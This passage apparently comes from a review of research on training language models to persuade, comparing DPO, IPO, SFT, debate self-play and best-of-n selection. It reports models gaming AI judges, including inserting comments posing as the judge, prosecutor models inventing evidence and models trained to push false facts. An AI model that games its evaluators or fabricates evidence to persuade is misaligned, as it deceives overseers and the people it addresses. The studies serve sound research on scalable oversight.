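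Newer models have trouble with this task too. *Follow My Lead* (2025) reports that the best of several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified only 62% of fallacies correctly. Random errors by the detector would tend to hide a real difference between DPO and SFT. A detector that reacts to certain phrases could show a difference where none exists, because training changes a model's phrasing.

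The arguments are also harder to judge because they are so short. Twenty words leave little room for evidence, and a strict reader could call "Urbanization increases pollution" a faulty generalization, although it is the chosen text in its pair. Mouchel and colleagues assumed that the human-written arguments contained no fallacies. Yet GPT-4 found fallacies in about a third of the arguments by models trained to imitate them, which suggests that the originals had quite a few. If both texts in a pair overgeneralize, DPO does little to discourage a model from doing the same. A longer essay has room to support such a claim, but it can also contain errors that only appear over several paragraphs, such as contradicting an earlier point.

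### Later experiments with other kinds of training

Two experiments from October 2026 found the same kind of gap in newer models, although both used reinforcement learning rather than DPO. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model on moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and judged them in pairs for the quality of their argument, and training favoured the winners. The model was a reasonably good judge of human-written arguments, agreeing with people in 78.5% of the pairs where its verdict didn't depend on the order of presentation.

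Rewarding answers that won on argument quality made the model sound surer of its conclusions without improving them. After training, it wrote "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. It also became more consistent. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy in identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted the assumptions in users' questions more often. Moral judgment isn't the same as logical soundness, however, and nobody rated the trained model's arguments.

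In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a larger Qwen model as the juror. The reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. With a sceptical juror, training increased the smaller model's average effect on that belief from 0.49 to 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training, both models invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one.

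Logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward did not favor them over misrepresentation or pressure. No people took part, and the same model played the juror and identified the bad tactics, so the exact numbers may not carry over to human jurors.

Wei and colleagues also trained the models to detect fabricated claims, which resembles FIPO's classification task, but this alone did not reliably make their persuasion more honest. The best results came from telling the models which tactics were acceptable, running a little SFT on honest examples and deducting reward for each bad tactic. This deduction applies to what a model writes, whereas FIPO's penalty applies to how a model classifies arguments that people and ChatGPT have already written.

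## Debate speeches trained against an AI judge

An AI judge that sees only one side of an argument is unlikely to notice what it leaves out. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained one model to debate a copy of itself and another to argue alone, each with SFT and then a variant of DPO. The trained debater beat its SFT starting point in 82.5% of their match-ups. The model that argued alone also persuaded its judge more often, but this poorly predicted how well it did with a different judge. These are early results from a small model, Llama 3 8B.

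### Debating a story the judge hasn't read

The debates were about short stories, with questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Both could read the whole story, which could exceed 10,000 tokens. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the speeches, in which software marked each quotation as genuine or false. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, discussed later, uses the same setup to evolve debating prompts.

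This information gap represents a gap in expertise. Arnesen and colleagues wanted to know whether a judge can supervise models that know more than it does, so they cared whether the judge reached the right answer as well as who won. In the first of two turns, the debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's. In the second, each debater wrote another speech after reading both openings.

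The SFT data included 564 speeches by human debaters and 2,010 by GPT-4-Turbo, mixed with general examples so that the model would continue to follow instructions. The judge was another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts on earlier debates. Without this fine-tuning, it gave overconfident percentages and agreed with a lone debater 72% of the time, although that debater defended the correct answer only half the time.

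### Turning the judge's confidence into a graded preference

To produce preference pairs, the model wrote two speeches on each of the chosen debater's turns, splitting the debate into two versions each time. After two turns, this gave four complete debates and three pairs of speeches. Each second speech's score was the judge's confidence at the end of its debate, and each opening speech's score was the average from the two debates that contained it. Both speeches in a pair defended the same answer, so the model learned how to argue for an answer rather than which answer to choose.

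Standard DPO would keep only the fact that one speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also kept how much better it did. If the judge's confidence in the debater's answer is C₁ after one speech and C₂ after the other, the target probability that the first speech is better is

$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(C_1 - C_2)\big)$$

where γ sets how strongly a difference in confidence counts. Training then brings the model's own implied probability, Q, close to this target:

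$$\mathcal{L} = -P \log Q - (1 - P) \log (1 - Q), \qquad Q = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_1) - \Delta_\theta(y_2)]\big)$$

When P is 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The full loss also includes a very small SFT term on the better speech.

The table shows the targets set by the graded loss, without the SFT term, for the debate settings of γ = 7 and beta = 0.5. The last column gives the change in the log-probability gap that minimizes the loss.

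| Confidence after speech 1 | Confidence after speech 2 | Target probability | Best change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 98.5% | 8.4 |
| 80% | 60% | 80.2% | 2.8 |
| 56% | 54% | 53.5% | 0.28 |

Standard DPO would set the target at 100% in all three rows, and its loss would keep falling however wide the gap became. The graded loss rises again once the gap passes the value in the last column. A pair the judge could barely tell apart therefore has little effect on the model.

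Two other versions of the reward replaced the confidence C with its logarithm or its logit, log(C/(1 − C)). A rise in confidence from 89% to 99% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 60% under plain confidence, but about six times as much under the logit. After one round of training, the log version beat a standard DPO model in 67% of match-ups and the logit version in 71%. Both lost to plain confidence, winning 41% and 42% of match-ups, so Arnesen and colleagues used plain confidence in the main experiment.

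These are large gains over standard DPO, and the change requires no new speeches. A similar loss could use other graded evidence, such as the difference in votes between two forum comments. However, the same judge supplied the confidences and decided these match-ups, so a model trained to fit that judge's preferences more precisely should do well here whether or not anyone else shares them.

### What the debater learned

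The main experiment had two rounds of DPO. The first trained the SFT model on 7,512 preference pairs drawn from its own speeches. The resulting model's speeches supplied another 7,512 pairs. The final run started again from the SFT model and trained it on both sets. In each match-up, the two models debated a question twice and swapped sides, so neither could win just by getting the easier answer to defend.

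The 82.5% win rate shows that DPO on a model's own speeches added a good deal to SFT on other people's speeches. We can't tell how much the rejected speeches contributed, because no model had further SFT on the winning speeches alone. We also can't tell how much SFT had helped, because the reported win rates don't include Llama before any debate training.

The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the SFT model's. The judge chose the correct answer 4 percentage points more often when two copies of the trained debater argued against each other than when two copies of the SFT model did. Nobody had told the debaters which answers were correct or rewarded them for the judge's accuracy. A plausible reason for the improvement is that a story usually contains more passages that support the right answer than the wrong one, so more quoting favors the debater arguing for the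 right answer.

Replying to the opponent seems to have made little difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge was as accurate after one turn, when neither debater had read the other's speech, as after two. In a format where two models argued for opposite answers without ever seeing each other's speeches, accuracy averaged 75% over training, close to the 77% for debates.

The published speeches are less impressive than the win rate. In one debate, the DPO model argued that a character wanted a permanent marriage by quoting a long passage in which he kicks the door of a broken lift. Its opponent complained that a quotation wasn't in the story, then quoted the same sentence. Counting quoted words to measure evidence includes padding like the lift passage.

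In both debates that Arnesen and colleagues published, the SFT model's speeches got stuck repeating the same few sentences until they reached the length limit, and the DPO model's speeches did so in one. The loops appeared before DPO began, so DPO's squeezing effect can't be their only cause. The original Llama's speeches didn't loop, although they contained no marked quotations and its second speeches often copied its first. Nobody rated the speeches for coherence or fluency.

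Longer speeches probably don't explain the trained debater's win rate, because nearly all the published speeches, before and after DPO, break off mid-sentence at the same length limit.

### Arguing without an opponent

Arnesen and colleagues also trained a second model, which they call a consultant, to defend an answer without an opponent. DPO raised the rate at which the judge accepted the consultant's answer from 36% to 52% (the paper also gives 50%). Part of this rise may be due to an unusually low starting rate. The judge had been trained on human and GPT-4-Turbo consultants, and may have accepted the SFT model's answers less often because its style was weaker or merely unfamiliar.

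After this training, the consultant was more convincing whether or not it was right, and the judge was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the judge accepted about 15 percentage points more answers with no change in accuracy, its acceptance of wrong answers must have risen by about as much as its acceptance of right ones.

Its speeches changed in the opposite direction from the debater's. It used 70% fewer quoted words, although this drop was barely significant. The prompt asked for new material in each speech, but 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated the first. In one published example, the second speech copies the first word for word.

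Arnesen and colleagues tested whether the models had learned to persuade judges other than the one they trained against. They had GPT-4o, without any special training, judge models from different stages of training. The win rates from GPT-4o and the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Some of what the consultants had learned apparently worked on the training judge but not on GPT-4o.

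This is a serious problem for claims about persuasive writing, because most persuasive writing, such as advertisements and opinion essays, resembles consultancy in having no opponent to argue the other side. The consultant's rise from 36% to 52% would have looked like greater persuasiveness if nobody had checked the judge's accuracy or tried another judge.

Even a correlation of 0.98 is limited evidence of general persuasiveness. OpenAI made both judges, so they may share weaknesses, and no people judged the trained models' debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that people and AI judges can react quite differently to debates. Claude Opus 4.5, with no extra training, wrote the debates, which were about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from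 41.3% to 57.6%, while an exchange with a lone consultant made no significant difference. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be chance. The AI judges started out far more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve, but their verdicts would still have been a poor guide to how the debates affected people.

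### The same weakness in newer models

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compared training with and without an opponent on mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. They used reinforcement learning instead of DPO to train a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the model had no opponent, the judge approved more and more of its solutions while fewer were correct. The model had learned to add comments written as if by the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training.

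Adding a critic, which was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then held up instead of falling. But the critic could also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew long and won almost every time.

When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions side by side and rewarded the one it preferred, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when each solution was judged separately. This bears directly on DPO, which also learns from choices between two responses. Both solutions came from the same model, and training gave it no incentive to expose how it misled the judge. In the debates about stories, the two speeches defended opposite answers, which may have made unsupported claims easier to spot.

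### Choosing a persuasion strategy

Preference pairs can also come from whether an AI listener changes its answer. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had models argue for false facts, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich. The same model played persuader and listener. It wrote messages using 11 strategies, such as appealing to authority or repeating the claim, and DPO trained it to favour messages that had worked over those that had failed. The aim was for the model to choose a suitable strategy by itself.

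The table gives the share of 1,919 test claims that the listener accepted. The last column is for the original model when instructed to use whichever strategy worked best for it.

| | Original model | After DPO | Original model, best strategy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 30.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.4% | 40.8% | 55.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 68.1% | 69.6% | 76.1% |

Without a strategy in the prompt, DPO helped two models slightly and made the third worse. The two gains are small enough to be due to chance, so they give little support to Ju and colleagues' conclusion that the training significantly improved persuasion. Adding a strategy to the prompt helped much more, although choosing the best of 11 strategies after seeing the results slightly overstates the effect.

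DPO looked better when the prompt named a strategy. Llama improved with all 11 strategies and Falcon with all but one, while Qwen got worse with seven. This suggests that the training made Llama and Falcon somewhat better at carrying out instructions, but there is less evidence that it taught them to choose a strategy. GPT-4o classified Llama's strategy as "argument quality" in 1,357 messages before training and 1,295 afterwards.

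The study has no SFT model, so it can't show whether DPO was the better way to train a persuader. It does show how much AI listeners differ. Telling Qwen to repeat its claim raised its success from 44.4% to 55.3%, while the same instruction lowered Llama's from 29.0% to 26.0%. A model trained against a listener like Qwen could easily learn to repeat itself, much as the consultant did.

### A debate study in which SFT added more

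In *InspireDebate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and DPO directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on debate examples that GPT-4o had written for 100 topics, each giving its reasoning before the argument. For DPO, models debated 510 other topics, and an automatic scoring system called InspireScore selected the better responses. InspireScore uses language models to rate presentation (emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance) and to check facts and logic. The same system then scored debates on 100 new topics.

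| | Presentation (0 to 1) | Facts and logic (0 to 1) | Overall (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.366 | 0.448 | 0.393 |
| DPO | 0.483 | 0.505 | 0.490 |
| SFT | 0.625 | 0.544 | 0.598 |
| SFT then DPO | 0.723 | 0.589 | 0.678 |

SFT raised the overall score about twice as much as DPO did, and using both gave the highest score. But in the ChangeMyView study, GPT-4.1 rated models lower after SFT. The most likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4o's examples were better than what Llama could already write, while many of the forum comments probably weren't.

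Some of SFT's gain may come from fewer refusals rather than better arguments. Safety training can make a model refuse to defend a controversial position, and Wang and colleagues designed their SFT examples partly to overcome this.

DPO's gain may be inflated because InspireScore was used both to choose the training pairs and to score the results. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with those of three experienced debaters, but that test used debates by the SFT model, before DPO training could exploit any weakness in the scoring. More reassuringly, human raters gave the finished system 0.737, close to InspireScore's 0.732, and gave the untuned model 0.383. But the finished system also searched the web for evidence, and the raters did not score the model with SFT alone, so their ratings can't show how much of the improvement came from DPO.

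## Political texts tested on readers

Most of the comparisons so far relied on AI judges, or on people who said which text they preferred. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured whether political texts changed readers' opinions. SFT on persuasive arguments made a small model's texts more effective, but further training with a variant of DPO added almost nothing. This preference training may have barely changed the model, and the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain from it.

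### Five groups of readers

The 835 participants were U.S. residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They considered ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation and whether to expand the Supreme Court. For each issue, they rated their agreement with a statement before and after reading a text for at least 45 seconds. The measure of persuasion is the average rise in agreement across the ten issues.

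Dalmiere and colleagues randomly divided the participants into five groups. One group read a neutral text, a single sentence repeating the statement, such as "The penny should stay in circulation." Another read texts by GPT-4. The other three read texts by successive versions of one model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 and the trained models tailored their texts to each reader, using answers to a questionnaire about age, education, political orientation and personal values.

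The trained model began as a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with weakened refusals. It then went through three stages, each building on the one before:

1. SFT on web pages that promote conspiracy theories.
2. SFT on arguments from a dataset about persuasion.
3. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, on pairs of arguments from the same dataset.

Anthropic released the persuasion dataset in 2024. People and several Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on less polarized subjects, such as the regulation of AI companions. Three readers rated their support for the claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading each argument.

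### How far opinions moved

| Text | Readers | Mean shift | Standard deviation | Shift beyond neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 156 | 0.056 | 0.153 | |
| Conspiracy SFT | 164 | 0.103 | 0.251 | 0.046 |
| Conspiracy SFT, persuasive SFT | 175 | 0.178 | 0.257 | 0.122 |
| Conspiracy SFT, persuasive SFT, IPO | 176 | 0.185 | 0.247 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 | 0.202 | −0.002 |

Persuasive SFT added 0.076 to the shift. Dividing this by the typical spread of readers' scores gives an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.30, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.006). IPO added only 0.007 (d = 0.03, p = 0.81). The test issues were more familiar and divisive than most subjects in Anthropic's dataset, so SFT's gain extended beyond the kind of topic used in training.

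These shifts are all small. Dalmiere and colleagues don't give the endpoints of the agreement scale, but if it ran from 1 to 5, like their scale for political orientation, a shift of 0.178 would be about 4% of its length. Readers of the neutral sentence also agreed more with the statement afterwards, so part of every shift probably comes from something other than the arguments, such as seeing the statement again.

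SFT's gain of 0.076 is also measured against Llama after its conspiracy training, which may have made the model worse at arguing. No group read texts by the original Llama, so some of the gain could come from recovering a skill that the model already had before that training.

### Which side the texts argued

A rise in agreement counts as persuasion only if the text argued for the statement, and Dalmiere and colleagues don't say which side the models took. During persuasive SFT, the model was instructed to reply with a more persuasive version of the user's text. If the user's text in the experiment was the statement, the models from the last two stages presumably both argued for it, so the comparison between SFT and IPO is probably sound.

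The conspiracy model's result is harder to interpret because the model was trained to write an opinion about the user's text, and an opinion can agree or disagree. If its texts were as persuasive as those written after persuasive SFT, but 31% of them argued against the statement, shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel and leave the average of 0.103 in the table. SFT would then have taught the model which side to argue, not how to argue better. There is no evidence that this happened, but a count of the texts on each side would have shown whether it did.

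The same problem could explain GPT-4's poor result. GPT-4 had a persuasive prompt and a profile of each reader, yet its texts shifted readers no more on average than a single neutral sentence did. But the shifts varied more among its readers than in the neutral group, which suggests that its texts moved some people up and others down. Texts that presented both sides, or argued against each reader's existing view, could do this.

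Other evidence also makes it unlikely that general-purpose models are this ineffective. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven recent models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

### What the null result rules out

A p-value of 0.81 means that the data are compatible with IPO having no effect, not that it had none. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a claim of no benefit would need a different kind of test. A confidence interval shows which effects remain plausible. The reported standard deviations and group sizes give the standard error of the difference between IPO and SFT:

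$$\sqrt{\frac{0.257^2}{175} + \frac{0.247^2}{176}} \approx 0.027$$

The 95% interval around the observed 0.007 runs from about −0.05 to 0.06, so IPO could have made the texts noticeably less persuasive or added nearly as much persuasiveness as persuasive SFT did.

The data also don't establish that IPO added less than SFT. SFT's gain was statistically significant and IPO's was not, but the difference between the two gains is 0.069, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.16, which includes zero.

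The groups were too small to settle this. With about 175 readers in each, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.30, the size of SFT's effect. If IPO's effect had been half that size, the result would have been significant less than a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required about 700 readers per group. Dalmiere and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of d = 0.33. They derived that figure from an earlier study of personalised persuasion, which is a poor guide to how much a further training stage might add.

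The planned analysis was an analysis of covariance, which compares group averages after adjusting for initial attitudes. It assumes that initial attitudes are related to the outcome in the same way in every group, that all groups have the same spread, and that the errors are normally distributed. The data violated all three assumptions. This matters little for the comparison between SFT and IPO, because the two groups had almost the same size and spread, and averages over 175 people are fairly reliable even when individual scores are not normally distributed.

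An average can hide different effects on people with different initial views, but the follow-up analysis of those effects appears to contain an error. For readers with a middling level of initial agreement, it puts IPO 0.121 below SFT and GPT-4 0.127 above neutral text, although the group averages in each pair are almost equal. The calculation may have compared the wrong groups, because 0.121 is close to the neutral group's deficit against persuasive SFT and 0.127 is close to IPO's lead over the neutral group.

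Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, which they call an oversight. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the result they want. Such a choice is unlikely to explain the null result, since they had predicted that IPO would help. It is a greater concern for SFT's gain, although a p-value of 0.006 would remain significant after correcting for three hypothesis tests.

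### A preference loss with a fixed target

IPO may also have had little chance to change the texts. It differs from DPO in how far it pushes the chosen and rejected responses apart. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPO because DPO can become too confident. Suppose 80% of people would prefer one response to another, but the dataset contains only one judgment of the pair. The chosen response then wins 100% of the time in the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 100% win rate implies an infinite difference in reward, so DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of beta.

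IPO rewards a response for its probability of winning, which can never exceed 1:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\, P(y \succ y' \mid x) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here μ is the distribution that supplied the responses in the dataset, and τ has the same role as beta. With this objective, raising the probability of a win from 98% to 99% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, whereas on the Bradley–Terry reward scale it counts almost 18 times as much.

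Consider a prompt with two equally common responses, one of which always beats the other. Against an opponent drawn at random from the two, the better response wins three quarters of the time, counting a draw against itself as half a win, and the worse one wins a quarter. In the best model under this objective, the log-probability gap has widened by the difference between those figures, one half, divided by τ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that training can use the same target for every pair in a dataset, which gives the IPO loss:

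$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \left( \Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2$$

Δ means the same here as in the DPO loss. The IPO loss is zero when the gap has widened by exactly 1/(2τ). If the gap widens further, the loss rises again and training narrows it.

Dalmiere and colleagues tried values of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85 for τ, which give targets of about 3.3, 1 and 0.6, but they don't say which value they used. Even the largest target would not correct the ranking in the first section's worked example, where the reference model gave the rejected text a lead of 10. IPO would reduce that lead only to 6.7. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), IPO ranks every pair correctly only if its target is large enough to overcome the reference model's bias.

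The software may have used a very different target. Dalmiere and colleagues trained with the TRL library. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library's version of IPO averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response instead of summing them. A target of 1 would then apply to the average per token. For two arguments of 300 tokens each, the total gap would have to widen by 300, and training would probably end long before the model reached that gap. How far the model moved would depend mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps.

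Dalmiere and colleagues used a very low learning rate for IPO, 0.0000003. They trained adapters, which are sets of added parameters, and left the original parameters unchanged. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* guide suggests about 0.00001 for adapters, which is 33 times as high. The lowest rate Dalmiere and colleagues tried for persuasive SFT was ten times as high as IPO's. Their adapters were unusually large, which may have made each step change the model more, so the rates are not strictly comparable. They report neither the number of preference pairs nor how far the gap widened, so we can't tell whether IPO had much effect on the model's writing.

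The researchers' method of choosing settings may have made a small change more likely. At each stage, they trained several versions and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, label sample outputs as coherent or gibberish. For the persuasion stages, the samples were responses to 36 prompts, including "The moon is made of cheese." They told DeepSeek-V3 to ignore rhetoric, so the selection did not favour persuasive texts. A version that IPO had barely altered would have passed this test as easily as the SFT model. The test could detect only severe failures of coherence, and it was the study's only check on coherence because the readers did not rate coherence or fluency.

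The last stage also used SFT alongside comparisons. LLaMA-Factory's *Arguments*, a guide to another training tool, defines one of the stage's settings as the weight of an SFT loss added to preference training. If the stage had produced a clear gain, some of it might have come from this extra SFT.

### Preference pairs from single readers

Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that IPO added little because most of what could be learned from Anthropic's arguments had already been learned during SFT. This is only partly convincing, because SFT apparently used all the arguments regardless of their ratings, so the ratings were new information for IPO. Preference training can also help when it reuses texts from SFT. In the experiment on fallacies, DPO brought one model many more wins even though SFT had already used every chosen argument.

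The preference pairs may be a bigger problem. Anthropic averaged the shifts of three readers to score an argument. Dalmiere and colleagues instead used each reader's shift separately, and apparently paired arguments for the same claim when the shifts differed by more than two points. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) counts 3,939 of these single-reader samples in the dataset. Each pair therefore compares two arguments using only one reader's reaction to each.

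This can easily put the arguments in the wrong order. Suppose argument A moved its three readers by 3, 0 and 0 points, and argument B moved its three readers by 2, 2 and 0. B was more persuasive on average. But the only two readers whose shifts differ by more than two points are the one A moved by 3 and the one B did not move, so the dataset would label A as the better argument.

Most of Anthropic's readers changed their rating by one point or not at all, so a difference of more than two points usually requires at least one unusual reader. Selecting large differences may therefore pick out unusual readers as much as good arguments. The starting rating matters too, because a reader who starts at the maximum of 7 cannot move up, however good the argument is.

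IPO also uses the same target for every pair. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), this strengthens the training signal from pairs that differ only slightly in quality and weakens it from pairs that differ clearly. The graded loss that Arnesen and colleagues used for debate speeches would have accounted for how much the shifts differed, but it would not have corrected for unusual readers.

Better pairs and a higher learning rate would allow a fairer test of what preference training adds after SFT, but they would not show which method teaches persuasion better, because no group read texts by a model that had preference training without persuasive SFT. On its own, IPO might have done nothing to make the conspiracy model more persuasive, or it might have taught much the same thing as SFT and moved readers as far. Either would fit the lack of a clear gain when IPO followed SFT. The benefit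 of SFT is also in dispute, because the results of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study of conversations, conflict with it.

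## Political conversations tested on people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained models to change people's political opinions in conversation. SFT on successful conversations added 0.26 points to the models' effect on a 100-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. Using a reward model to choose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies added 2.32 points. For static political texts, by contrast, SFT helped and IPO added almost nothing.

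### Measuring persuasion in a conversation

The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, all UK adults recruited through Prolific. Some took part in more than one experiment, so there were 42,357 different people. Each participant considered one of 707 political positions, for example that police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public spaces. They answered three questions about the position on a scale from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, chatted with a model and then answered the same questions again.

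The model was instructed to persuade the participant of the position without revealing this aim. Because the instructions specified which side to argue, shifts in opposite directions could not cancel out, as they may have in the experiment on static texts. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group, who chatted with a model about harmless topics such as cats or office work. Participants could stop after two turns without losing pay, but they continued for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

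Conversations persuaded people more than single messages did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them about 3 points more than the message did. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the conversation moved them 3.6 points more.

### Imitation and selection in one experiment

The second experiment compared the two kinds of training on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues first fine-tuned both models on 100,000 ordinary conversations so that the models could chat. For SFT, they then trained the models further on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

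They fine-tuned GPT-4o as the reward model on 56,283 conversations, both successful and unsuccessful. It learned to predict, from any point in a conversation, how far the participant's opinion would have moved by the end. Each time a participant wrote a message, Llama drafted 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-n selection, which came close to DPO in the first DPO paper's chat experiment, where n was 128.

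Each Llama model ran in four versions. The table gives their persuasive effects in points.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion training | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| SFT | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Reward model | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| SFT and reward model | 9.07 | 9.93 |

Across both models, SFT added 0.26 points (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.69, p = 0.23) and the reward model added 2.32 (1.89 to 2.75). There was no sign that either method changed the other's effect (p = 0.56 for the interaction). The reward model raised the 8B model's score from about 6 points to 9, slightly above the 8.6 points that GPT-4o scored in the same experiment without either method.

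The comparison included more than 19,000 people, so the lack of a clear gain from SFT is much more informative than the lack of one from IPO in the much smaller experiment on static texts. SFT is very unlikely to have produced a gain close to the reward model's.

The design probably made SFT look weaker than it was, though. Models without SFT received one of eight instructions at random. Seven described a strategy, such as telling stories or presenting evidence, and the eighth just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The SFT models received no strategy. In this experiment, the eight instructions averaged about 0.46 points better than the plain one alone. If strategies would have helped the SFT models as much, the true gain from SFT was about 0.7 points, still less than a third of the gain from the reward model.

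### How selection differs from DPO

Best-of-n selection leaves a model's weights (its learned parameters) unchanged, whereas DPO changes them. The Llama model that generated the 12 replies was therefore the same with and without the reward model.

What changes is the distribution of the replies that people see. Let F(y) be the share of the model's own replies that the reward model would score below y. To reach the participant, a reply has to be drafted and then beat the other n − 1 drafts. If no two drafts have the same score, its new probability is

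$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) = n\, F(y)^{\,n-1}\, \pi(y \mid x)$$

With 12 drafts, the replies that the reward model scores highest become almost 12 times as likely, and a middling reply (F = 0.5) becomes about 170 times less likely. In the best model under DPO's objective, each text's original probability is likewise multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Choosing among drafts therefore tests what a signal of better and worse adds to imitation. The reward model learned from failures as well as successes, much as DPO learns from rejected texts, while SFT used only successful conversations.

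The factor can never exceed 12, while DPO with a small beta can change the odds between two texts by a factor of many thousands. Selection therefore can't exaggerate a small preference as much as DPO did when it turned nearly every word into a heading, and it has no training step that could accidentally lower the probability of good replies. It also can only choose replies the model would have drafted anyway. DPO with the same data might have gained more than 2.32 points, or it might have damaged the model.

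The reward model also had two advantages unrelated to learning from failures. It trained on six times as many conversations as the SFT models did, and it was a version of GPT-4o, which is far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Some of the gain may reflect GPT-4o's existing ability to recognise a good reply. The experiment could not show how much, because it had no group in which GPT-4o chose among the drafts without the reward-model training.

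### Little gain for the strongest models

The same procedure had a much smaller effect on commercial models. In the second experiment, it made no significant difference for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 combined (−0.08 points, p = 0.86). In the third, which used 20 drafts per turn and included Grok 3 and a newer GPT-4o, the gain was 0.80 points. The weighted average gain across both experiments was 0.63 points, added to an effect of 9.8 points without selection.

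Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developers' own training had made these models more consistent, so their drafts differed less and choosing among them with the reward model helped less. This is arithmetically plausible. If the drafts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. Halving the spread of the scores halves that gain, whereas going from 12 drafts to 20 only raises it from 1.63 to 1.87 standard deviations. A developer who builds preference pairs from a model's own drafts would have the same problem.

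### Why imitating success added so little

A large shift in opinion may be due to the listener rather than the argument, as with the single-reader ratings of static texts. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to correct for this by predicting each person's final rating from the initial rating, the issue, and characteristics such as age, politics and trust in AI. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which the final rating exceeded the prediction by the most. This removes the influence of everything they measured, but much of the listener's influence remains.

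A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The published standard errors imply that final ratings scatter by about 15 points around what the initial ratings would predict. Suppose that the quality of the conversations also varies, with a standard deviation worth 2 points of persuasion. The top quarter of a bell curve lies 1.27 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the selected conversations would be better than average by only

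$$1.27 \times \frac{2^2}{15} \approx 0.34 \text{ points}$$

The 2 is a guess, but if it is right, a model that imitated the selected conversations perfectly would improve on the average conversation by about a third of a point, which is close to what SFT achieved. Most of the conversations in the SFT training set would then have been selected because of the listener.

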